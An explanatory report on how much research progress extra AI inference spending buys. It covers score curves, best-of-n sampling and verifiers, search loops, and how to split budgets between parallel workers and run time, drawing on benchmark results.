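# How much research progress extra AI inference spending buys

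## What is being exchanged, and how the rate is measured

Inference compute is the computation a trained AI model uses when it runs, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The same model can use more of it by reasoning longer before it answers, working on a task for days instead of minutes, making many attempts at one problem, or running as many copies at once. All of this costs money and often improves the results, up to a point. If a laboratory spends another $1,000 on running a model, how much more progress does it make on a research problem? Would it have made more by spending the money on a researcher's pay or a better model?

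Most of the evidence comes from agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. An agent working on a research problem uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that developers sell by the million. It also uses experiment compute, the processor time for the tests and training runs it proposes, and it takes hours or days of elapsed time. These three resources have no natural exchange rate, because an agent can use many tokens on one small experiment or use few tokens and launch hundreds of experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models choose experiments, sets separate limits of 40 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) and 120 hours of elapsed time. Comparing only experiment compute then gives a compute multiplier, which is the amount an expert needs to reach a given score divided by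 the amount the researcher needs to reach it.

Inference spending can buy a faster program, a language model with a lower loss (its error in predicting text), or a solved problem. The broadest measure of progress in AI research is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles algorithmic efficiency.

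An agent whose success rate is rising by fewer and fewer percentage points may still be improving steadily when its reliability is measured in "nines". METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, suggests this scale, noting that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45% (METR, 24 July 2026). The number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so the step from 90% to 99% is as large as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

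### Score curves

The basic object is the score curve, s(x), which gives the score reached on a task after spending x on it. METR describes two common shapes.

With log-linear returns, each doubling of spending adds the same number of points. Suppose an agent scores 20 out of 100 after $10 and gains 4 points per doubling, so its score after x dollars is s(x) = 20 + 4 log₂(x/10). The first doubling takes the score from 20 to 24 for another $10, while the tenth takes it from 56 to 60 for another $5,120, so a dollar buys 1/512 as much in the tenth doubling as in the first. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found roughly this pattern on hacking tasks, where each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate.

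With a power law, each doubling of spending raises performance by the same percentage. For example, if a program handles s(x) = 1,000 × (x/10)^0.1 requests per second after x dollars of tuning, it handles 1,000 after $10, and every doubling multiplies its speed by 2^0.1, or about 1.072. The first doubling adds 72 requests per second and the tenth adds 134, from 1,866 to 2,000. The return per dollar still falls by a factor of about 274 between the first doubling and the tenth, compared with 512 if every doubling added the same number of requests per second.

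The exponent, 0.1 here, is the elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Growth economists use it to describe the returns to human research effort. A power law has a constant elasticity, but the elasticity of the log-linear curve above falls from 0.29 at 20 points to 0.10 at 60, so anyone quoting an elasticity from such a curve has to say which point it applies to.

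Charts of these results usually put spending on a logarithmic axis, where log-linear returns appear as a straight rising line that looks encouraging. The philosopher Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that such a line means costs rise exponentially for constant gains. The line must also bend eventually, because no test score can exceed 100%. Ord describes an S-curve that looks straight in the middle, from roughly 20% to 80%.

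*EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 day-long tasks from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, gives some support for the S-shaped curve. Its formula is S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β), where t is working time, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β is the steepness. Fitted to averages over many tasks, this curve missed the data by 0.39 points on a 100-point scale, against 0.72 for a log-linear curve. The S-shaped curve has three adjustable parameters and the log-linear one has two, which makes a close fit easier. Three other S-shaped formulas did almost as well (0.398 to 0.404), so the results support a bend in the curve but not one particular formula. Scores on single tasks were much less smooth, with long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs, so the fitted curve is a decent guide to returns across a large set of problems but a poor guide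 to what another $1,000 will achieve on one of them.

### Why there is no single rate

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with token budgets well above the usual ones. The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget from the top of the usual range to the new limit. The last column gives that gain per doubling of the budget.

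| Benchmark | Token budget | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.03 |

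The rates differ by a factor of about a hundred. TerminalBench's gain per doubling of budget is not far behind FrontierMath's, though its total gain appears small because its budget rose by only 37%. The FrontierMath figure rests on twelve problems, with a spread of 11 points either way, so the order of these top two means little. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) offers a plausible reason for the differences. Extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

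The starting point also matters, because an agent that begins with a program another agent has already tuned is in effect starting part-way along the curve, as METR (2026) argued in a study of spending on a model-training contest. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar within tasks by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task at the same elapsed time. It used two benchmarks, AutoLab (research engineering) and FrontierSWE (software engineering). When a run was 10 points behind its siblings, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. A long spell without progress made an improvement less likely to come soon but had no detectable effect on its size.

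The rate also depends on the model. AISI estimated the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that the best current models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. This is a sevenfold increase in task length for a twentyfold increase in tokens, an elasticity of about 0.65 over that range. Older models gained less from the same increase in budget.

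### Ways to report the rate

METR's note of 24 July lists the ways to reduce a score curve to a number, and one example can illustrate all of them. The example compares the log-linear agent from above, whose curve is A(x), with a person who gains one point for every $100 of pay, so that H(x) = x/100.

| Metric | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | A(x) at a chosen x | 48 points at $1,280 |
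| Score at the plateau | A(x) where further spending adds almost nothing | None while the curve stays log-linear |
| Spending at fixed score | Smallest x at which A(x) reaches the target | $1,280 for 48 points |
| Marginal return | Points per doubling | 4 |
| Elasticity | Percentage gain in score per 1% more spending | 0.12 at 48 points |
| Score net of cost | Largest value of A(x) − x/100, with a point worth $100 | 37.6 points, at $577 |
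| Pass or fail against a person | Whether the agent matches the person's score on the same budget | Pass at $4,000, fail at $6,000 |
| Human-equivalent spending | What the person needs to match A(x) | $4,800, for the agent's $1,280 |
| Expenditure horizon | Largest budget at which A(x) is at least H(x) | About $5,660 |
| Largest saving | Maximum of the person's cost for the same score minus x | About $3,760, at $577 |
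| Relative cost at fixed score | Person's cost divided by agent's cost | 3.75 at 48 points |

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human given the same money make equal progress. It is nearly ten times the $577 at which the saving peaks. At $577, the next dollar buys as much progress from the agent as from the person, so a buyer should switch to the person there, provided the person can continue from the agent's result at the usual rate. Beyond that point, the agent's total stays ahead until the horizon only because of its early lead.

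The AI researcher Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, and he wants evaluators to publish whole curves of score against spending. METR considers the score at any reasonable budget sufficient when the curve flattens early. When curves keep climbing, each single-number summary fails in a different way. The spending needed to reach a fixed score has no finite value for a model that never reaches it, and newer models do seem to reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price. The expenditure horizon requires the agent and human curves to cross, so it can't be measured once agents beat people at every budget, though the cost ratio at a fixed score still can.

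### Longer runs, separate budgets and larger tasks

The cheapest way to draw a score curve is to let one run continue and record its progress. McFadyen and colleagues did this by crediting each run with its final score from the token count at which it first reached that score, then averaging over runs. But agents can quit early. In the AutoLab data of Zheng and colleagues, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically with about two-thirds of the allotted time unused. Early stopping accounts for 28% of the curve's late flattening, a share that could be mistaken for diminishing returns. It also changes how the models rank. The two models that stopped earliest had the lowest gains per unit of allotted time but the highest per unit of time worked.

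An evaluator can instead start separate runs with different budgets. This may produce a different curve, because an agent that expects a week may spend the first day building test tools that an agent with only one day would skip. In that case, the week-long run's results after one day understate what an agent could achieve with a one-day budget. METR notes that the two methods are comparable only if a run depends on its past and not on expectations about its future, and that nobody knows how large the difference is in practice.

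Comparisons across tasks bring in something else entirely, since bigger jobs take more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose with the time a skilled human would take, as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Its rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. (Those round numbers climb faster than an exponent of 1 would allow, so they are orders of magnitude at best.)

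Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, proposed dividing an agent's cost by the human cost of the same task. Suppose last year's agent cost $5 to run on a job worth $100 of human labor, and this year's costs $20 on a job worth $400. The cost has quadrupled, but the ratio is still 5%. Greenblatt would not call that inference scaling, because the same level of effort is being applied to a larger task. If this year's agent had cost $80, the ratio would have risen to 20%, and some of the new ability would have come from heavier spending. Gains from raising the ratio run out as it approaches one, because beyond that point a person is cheaper. Ord raised a related worry that if costs grow faster than the length of the tasks agents can finish, part of the growth in task length comes from spending more on compute. Both concerns are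 about the ratio of agent cost to human cost, which a chart of total tokens does not show.

### What a full account of cost includes

METR's rule is that x should include every cost, experiments as well as inference, but published figures often leave some out. *AlphaLab* (2026), a system of agents that run optimization research, reports about $120 to $200 per research campaign for tokens alone; GPU time would add roughly $100 to $600. On METR's model-training runs, experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs. Papers also use different GPU prices. *AlphaLab* assumes $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, a common data-center GPU, while *AIProver* (2026), a system that writes machine-checkable proofs, uses a list price of $6.88. *AIProver*'s accounting is otherwise a good example to follow, because it charges for all 144 GPU-hours reserved, including idle time, and counts new input, cached input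 and output tokens separately.

Checking results costs money too, and so do failed runs. If one method had a larger budget than its rival, nobody can tell whether the method or the extra money produced the gain. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) criticizes reporting in the field for leaving this unclear.

Human time is the easiest cost to forget. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project that used about 2,400 GPU-hours, tens of millions of tokens, and one to two hours of a researcher's attention a day while the agent was active. The GPU time would cost $5,000–7,000 at *AlphaLab*'s prices. If the researcher supervised the agent on all fifty working days, that time would have cost more than the GPUs, at $7,500–15,000, based on the $150 an hour that METR assumes for a junior AI researcher.

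## Many attempts at one problem: best-of-n and the need for a verifier

The simplest way to spend more on inference is best-of-n sampling, which runs a model on the same problem n times and keeps the highest-scoring attempt. The attempts are independent, so they can all run at once. The method needs a verifier, meaning any procedure that checks or scores an attempt, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a timed run. If the verifier is perfect and the problems are pass-or-fail, the result depends only on coverage, the share of problems that at least one of the n attempts solves.

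### How coverage grows

If each attempt independently solves a problem with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with ten attempts, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. Each attempt multiplies the chance of failure by 1 − p, so the returns don't diminish when measured in nines of reliability, and doubling the attempts doubles the number of nines.

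The problems in a benchmark have very different values of p, and averaging over them changes the shape of the curve. Suppose p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, so that as many problems lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. The average of 1 − (1 − p)^n is then close to (ln n + 0.58)/ln(10,000) for n up to about a thousand.

| Attempts | Coverage of one problem with p = 1% | Coverage of the mixed set |
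|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 32% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Between 10 and 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase adds about 24 points. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and each further multiplication of n solves the next hardest group. The log-linear trend comes entirely from this spread of difficulty, as no single problem in the set has a log-linear curve.

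Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) documented this slow rise in *Large Language Monkeys*, using models that are now long out of date. They drew 10,000 samples per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% to 56%, or about 5 points per doubling. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Each attempt cost 0.72 cents, so 250 cost about $1.80 per issue. Some very small models also gained a lot. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But every Pythia model stayed at zero on a set of programming-contest problems after 10,000 attempts, and no budget helps much when p is practically zero.

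For most models and tasks, the formula c = exp(a·n^b) fitted the coverage curve reasonably well. Both a and b are negative, so −ln c shrinks as a power of n, although on any single problem it shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traced the power law to the very hard problems. If the density of the single-attempt success rate p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), the average failure rate falls as n^(−α). With α = 0.3, for example, halving the share of unsolved problems takes ten times as many attempts. Consistent with this explanation, when testers repeatedly tried to get harmful answers out of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the success rates of their attempts had no such tail of very hard cases, and the average curve did not follow a power law.

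### When nobody can tell which attempt is right

A buyer benefits from coverage only if something picks out the correct attempt. Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing among answers to mathematics problems without an automatic checker: the most common answer, the answer scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to rate responses), and a vote weighted by those scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, increasing spending a hundredfold, from 100 samples to 10,000, raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. The accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

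Voting stops improving because a correct answer that turns up in 2% of samples loses to a wrong one that turns up in 20%, however many samples there are. Scoring stops improving because the checker accepts some wrong attempts. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. If p is 0.1%, then 1,000 attempts yield on average one correct solution and ten wrong ones that pass, so only about 9% of accepted attempts are right. More attempts produce more of both in the same proportion, so the chance that the chosen one is right stays at about 9%. Rejecting correct attempts does much less harm. A checker that randomly rejects half of them halves p, and doubling n roughly makes up for it.

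Real test suites make both kinds of error. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results on the same code. For 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Brown and colleagues also read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers on school mathematics problems. Over 90% were sound, even on problems the model rarely got right, so a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect.

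Later work on hard mathematics avoids the selection problem by requiring proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to grade attempts on open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Its checker compiles each submission in isolation, requires the theorem to match a trusted copy exactly, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. A wrong proof is therefore very unlikely to pass, but the theorem itself can still be a mistranslation of the original problem. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps one model working on a Lean proof until the checker accepts it. The system produced short disproofs of several conjectures that people had translated into Lean incorrectly, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. A large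 search will also find errors like these, so someone still has to read the formal statement even though Lean checks the proof.

### The best of n scored attempts

Many research tasks have a continuous score, such as a program's speed or a model's loss, and then the best attempt keeps improving with n. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of n lies on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where

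m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. This gives about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. For large n it grows like √(2 ln n), which is slower than log-linear. Suppose attempts to tune a program cost $20 each and average a 1.50-fold speedup, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected best is then 1.65 for $200, 1.75 for $2,000 and 1.82 for $20,000. Doubling the gain from ten attempts takes nearly 600.

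The gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so repetition helps little when a model's attempts are all alike. It also depends on the upper tail of the score distribution. If the chance of exceeding a score s falls off only as s^(−k), the expected best score grows as n^(1/k), and large numbers of attempts help much more than they would under a normal distribution. They help less if the score has a hard ceiling.

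METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) is an early example from AI research. It tested agents that write GPU kernels, the small programs that perform a neural network's basic operations. A summary of the study, *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high achieved an average speedup of 1.81x for about $20 per task, with power-law gains up to 300 attempts. The original benchmark had found a speedup of 1.05x for less than $1 per task. METR also changed the agent software and the prompts and filtered the problems, so extra attempts account for only part of that difference. The same summary puts the break-even point at 27 hours of H100 time per workload. A 1.81x speedup saves about 12 of those hours, worth $20 at $1.65 an hour. The power-law gains suggest that the distribution of results has a heavier upper tail than a normal curve,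 though later attempts building on earlier ones could also produce such gains.

Timings vary between runs, and training results vary with the random seed, so luck is likely to have contributed to the top score. Suppose the observed score is true quality plus an independent error, both normal, and let r be the share of the observed variance that comes from true quality. An attempt that scores d above the mean then has a true quality only r × d above the mean, on average. If σ is the standard deviation of the observed scores, the top scorer of n attempts is expected to score m(n)σ above the mean, but its expected true gain is r·m(n)σ. Selection without noise would have an expected gain of √r·m(n)σ, because the standard deviation of true quality is √r·σ.

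If half the variance in scores is noise, the true gain from picking the highest-scoring attempt is half the gain in score, and about 71% of the gain from noise-free scoring. With 100 attempts, the winner scores 3.55 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.77 above the mean. Noise-free scoring would gain 2.51. Matching that without reducing the noise would take about 3,000 attempts.

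Measuring again is usually a much cheaper remedy. Averaging four measurements of every attempt raises r from 0.5 to 0.8, and raises the true gain from 71% to 89% of the noise-free gain. Retesting only the leaders costs even less, and a new measurement of the winner gives an unbiased estimate if it wasn't used to choose the winner. That is a good reason to re-validate agents' claimed gains, as METR did for the NanoGPT contest. Errors are more dangerous when they have a much heavier tail than true quality. If a bug occasionally lets a program record an impossible time, the winner is almost certainly a product of the bug once n is large enough, and further attempts make the choice worse.

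The correction requires knowing n and the spread of the losing scores. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that a published result may have been selected after the fact from many attempts. Only 38% of the 24 systems in its sample came with the random seeds or execution traces that would let a reader reproduce a run.

### Many short attempts or a few long ones

A fixed budget can buy many short attempts or a few long ones. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared the two on 216 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, all published after the release of the models they tested. They tried three ways of spending up to $2 per problem: repeated calls to the model, each for a complete solution; one run of SWE-agent, which can write, run and debug code in a terminal; and three SWE-agent runs, each with a third of the money.

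Repeated calls solved more problems than the agent at any given budget, across all the models and all three difficulty divisions. They also solved more per model call, so the agent's higher cost per call does not explain the gap. When GPT-4.1 classified the agents' failures, the most common, at 19.3%, was using an algorithm too slow for the problem. Another 7.4% were runs that kept making small changes to the same wrong approach.

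The official Codeforces judge graded every attempt, and one success was enough to count a problem as solved. A user without a free and reliable judge would lose much of the advantage of repeated calls. The study also used only one agent framework, with models as old as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it is weak evidence about today's agents built for this kind of problem.

Its rule for spending a budget follows from the coverage formula and should outlast the particular models. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, a budget of C dollars pays for C/c attempts. They all fail with probability

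(1 − p)^(C/c) = exp(C × ln(1 − p)/c).

Only ln(1 − p)/c, the log failure probability per dollar, depends on the method, so the best method is the one that makes it most negative. The proof treats the number of attempts as continuous, so the rule holds when the budget is large compared with the price of one attempt.

An alternative measure is the cost of a pass, c/p, which is the expected spending per success. The two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose method A costs $1 per try and succeeds half the time, while method B costs $2 and succeeds 95% of the time. A costs $2.00 per success and B costs $2.11, so A is slightly better by the cost of a pass. But with $4 to spend, four tries of A all fail 6.25% of the time, while two tries of B both fail only 0.25% of the time. The cost of a pass suits a buyer who will keep paying until something works, and Dong and Shigida's rule suits one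 with a fixed budget.

The rule also determines when to stop an attempt and start afresh. Claude Sonnet 4 solved one easy problem in just under 30% of single calls. On that problem, SWE-agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls, because each call had to process a longer history. Its best spending limit per attempt was therefore finite, and even at that limit it did worse per dollar than single calls.

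Longer attempts did better in a different setting. Moalla and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro five Erdős problems to prove in Lean. One long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time for an average of $138, including the cost of failures, while three separate attempts needed $202 to reach that rate. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. The results likely differ from those on Codeforces because Lean returns errors and a list of unproved steps after every edit, which the model can use throughout a long attempt. The h1 system also condenses its history periodically, which reduces the cost of later calls. Five problems are too few to settle the question, but the result is compatible with Dong and Shigida's rule, under which the best length of an attempt depends on how fast p rises with spending.

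Repeated attempts help little when a method has almost no chance of solving a problem. All sixteen of h1's attempts at a sixth problem, Erdős 125, ended with Lean timing out. AlphaProof Nexus solved it using the same underlying model with a more elaborate search procedure. On a varied set of problems, splitting the budget between methods can therefore work better than spending it all on the method with the best average performance.

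### Attempts on open research problems

With Lean as the verifier, researchers can measure the returns to spending on unsolved problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, and the models resolved 147 with a budget of $50 per attempt. On a random subset of 100, the best model resolved 44 at $200 per attempt. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians.

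Adamczewski and Bloom chose much harder problems, 68 conjectures that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person resolved them. At $300 per attempt, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them and four other models resolved none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets and different settings, brought the total to five.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
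|---|---|---|
| Erdős 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Erdős 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Erdős 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Erdős 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Erdős 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The pooled success rate of 14 in 192, or about 7%, describes none of these problems well. Two needed only one attempt, three needed a handful, and the other 56 probably have an average chance below 2% per attempt. The original run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each. That figure is somewhat too high, because some of the money went on solving the same problems again, and the original run had already solved Erdős 1 at a cost above the $300 limit. Even so, the average return fell steeply once the model had solved the problems that were easy for it.

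OpenAI has published a rarer kind of evidence, a curve showing how the probability of solving one famous problem varies with compute. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. After verifying the proof, it measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute (also called test-time compute). Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports from OpenAI's chart that the success rate was only about half even with the largest token budget. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time, so this model did not need a rare stroke of luck to find the proof.

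OpenAI drew the curve for a problem its model had already solved, from a collection of Erdős problems it was testing the model on. Picking a solved problem is a kind of best-of-n, and success rates on the rest of the collection could be far lower. A little human knowledge can also replace some of the compute. Understanding AI reports that soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint.

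The original proof was in ordinary mathematical prose, and outside mathematicians had to check it. If half the proofs were correct, checkers would read an average of two for each correct one. If only 1% were correct, they would read an average of a hundred, and their time could easily cost more than the tokens.

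## Search and longer runs on research tasks

In a search loop, the agent proposes a change to a program, tests it, keeps it if the score improves, and then proposes a change to the improved version. Small gains can add up this way, unlike in best-of-n sampling, which keeps one of several independent attempts and discards the rest. However, proposals in a search loop have to wait for earlier tests, and a poor choice at the start can affect every later change.

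In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a simple version of this loop, called autoresearch. An agent edited the training script of a small language model and tested each edit with a five-minute training run on one H100. According to Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20, which together made training to the level of GPT-2 about 11% faster. The tests used 58 hours of GPU time, which would cost roughly $120–175 at *AlphaLab*'s prices, excluding tokens.

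Only one change in 35 helped. If the 20 gains were equal, each was about 0.6%, which is all the agent would have gained by testing every change against the original script and keeping only the best one. Some of the gains were probably luck, since the changes that worked included new random seeds. But Karpathy reports that the improvements were additive and also improved nanochat, his small language-model project, so most of the 11% gain is probably real.

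Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a population of programs and has Gemini models rewrite them. It made one of the kernels used in training Gemini 23% faster, and it found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Google has so much computing capacity that the 0.7% would pay for a very long search. TTT-Discover (January 2026) also trains the model while the search is running. Cunningham and Shetty report that it beat the best human version of a GPU kernel used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, by more than 15%.

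These successes don't show how much of the gain came from building on earlier results and how much came from making more attempts. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, separated the two effects on 30 machine-learning contests from Kaggle. Their score is the percentile an agent would have reached on the human leaderboard. Eight agents that started from scratch on every attempt, each with its own GPU, averaged 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72. Eight agents that drew on a shared pool of programs reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. A single agent that built on its own earlier programs reached 63.5 after 72 hours, so without sharing, the other seven GPUs added less than two points by the end.

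### Dividing a budget between workers and time

AIRA2 runs N workers for t hours, each an agent with its own GPU. Whenever a worker is free, the system picks a program from a shared pool, favoring higher-scoring ones, and the worker tries to improve it. In 15% of cases, the worker combines two programs instead. The result goes back into the pool with its score, and no worker waits for another. The budget is C = N × t GPU-hours, which excludes the cost of tokens.

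Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted the average percentile P with the formula

P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1).

For Gemini 3.0 Pro, α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, with t in hours. These constants match the reported scores only if the logarithms are base 10. The two logarithms make returns diminish in both time and workers. Because the logarithms are multiplied together, an extra worker raises g more when every worker has longer to run.

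P always rises with g, so the best way to split a fixed C is the one that maximizes log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1). Write x = βN and y = γt. Their product is βγC, which the budget fixes. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

(1 + x) log(1 + x)/x = (1 + y) log(1 + y)/y.

The function on each side rises steadily, so the two sides can be equal only if x = y. Then βN = γC/N, and

N* = √(γC/β), t* = √(βC/γ).

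Doubling the budget therefore calls for 1.41 times as many workers, each running 1.41 times as long.

With 72 GPU-hours, for example, N* = √(2.631 × 72/4.854) ≈ 6.2, so the best split under the formula is six workers for 12 hours each. The table shows the formula's predictions for other ways of using the same 72 GPU-hours.

| Workers | Hours each | Predicted percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 63.0 |
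| 2 | 36 | 66.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 68.2 |
| 6 | 12 | 68.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 68.4 |
| 24 | 3 | 65.7 |
| 72 | 1 | 58.1 |

Anything from four to eight workers scores within about a third of a point of the best, so the exact value of N* hardly matters, but a single long run scores more than five points below the best. Even with the best split, each doubling of the total budget adds less than the last. Going from 72 to 144 GPU-hours adds 3.9 points, the next doubling adds 3.3 and the one after that adds 2.8.

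The evidence for the formula is good within a narrow range. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers for up to 72 hours, with three runs per contest, and the formula explains 98% of the variance in the average scores. Eight workers scored 59.9 after three hours, compared with the formula's 59.6, and one worker scored 56.8 after 24 hours, compared with 57.4. Nobody tested more than eight workers, so the last two rows of the table and the gains from the doublings above are extrapolations.

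The formula also assumes that enough time or enough workers would eventually win every contest, but some contests showed no sign of this. Between 3 and 72 hours, eight workers climbed from the 31st percentile to the 78th in a contest on molecular properties, but only from 8.1 to 8.4 in one on detecting toxic comments, and they slipped from 13.9 to 12.5 in one on the progression of a lung disease. Many winning Kaggle solutions are also public, so a longer search may partly give the model more chances to recall one, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge.

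The constants carry over to another model only roughly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept β, refitted α and γ on runs with one and two workers, and predicted the eight-worker scores with a typical error of 3.6 points. The new γ is much lower, at 0.481, which would reduce the best number of workers for 72 GPU-hours from six to three. But the refitted curve predicts a score of about 62 for eight workers after three hours, and they reached 71.7, so it badly underestimates this model's early progress. The evidence for using an intermediate number of workers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular optimum N*.

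Several short searches also worked better than one long one in a study of stock-picking formulas. In *From Search to Research*, Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 tasks, each of which was to turn an idea from a financial report into a "factor", a formula that ranks Chinese shares. The agents tested each version on past prices, and a separate program scored it on a later period that the agents never saw. For all three models compared, five independent searches of two rounds each beat one search of ten rounds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, scored 89.8 with the short searches and 83.4 with the long one.

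Independent workers did badly in AIRA2, by contrast, but the budgets were very different. Deng and colleagues had ten rounds in total, while AIRA2's workers had three days. Fresh starts are probably most valuable early on, when the main risk is committing to a bad idea, and sharing becomes more valuable once there are good programs to share.

### Where longer runs stopped paying

In 2024, AI agents started fast on research tasks but soon stalled. Wijk and colleagues' *RE-Bench* compared them with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but many later studies have looked for the same point at which experts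 overtake agents. Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern by supposing that some improvements are beyond an agent at any budget, so it finds the easy ones faster than a person would and then stops improving.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, set harder problems. They took five award-level machine-learning papers from 2025, removed the new method from each paper's code, and asked an agent running GPT-5 to beat the remaining methods. Each run had 12 hours, a single GPU, and $10 of API credit to pay for the model. Only one run in 15 beat the strongest remaining method, though it also scored about 7% above the removed method. Progress typically stopped after about nine hours, and giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results.

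Agents stalled even sooner on an engineering task. In *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), an agent has to set up a server that runs a given language model as fast as possible on one H100. The score is the speedup over a basic PyTorch version, averaged over four kinds of workload, and a run that ends without a valid server counts as 1×. The benchmark's developers gave three Claude models 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours:

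| Model | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92× | 2.96× | 2.92× | 2.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.42× | 3.37× | 3.31× | 3.24× |

The third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rose from 1.05× to 1.35×. The small declines after two hours mean little, because the two-hour figures have standard errors of about 1. The table shows no measurable gain for these models from six more hours.

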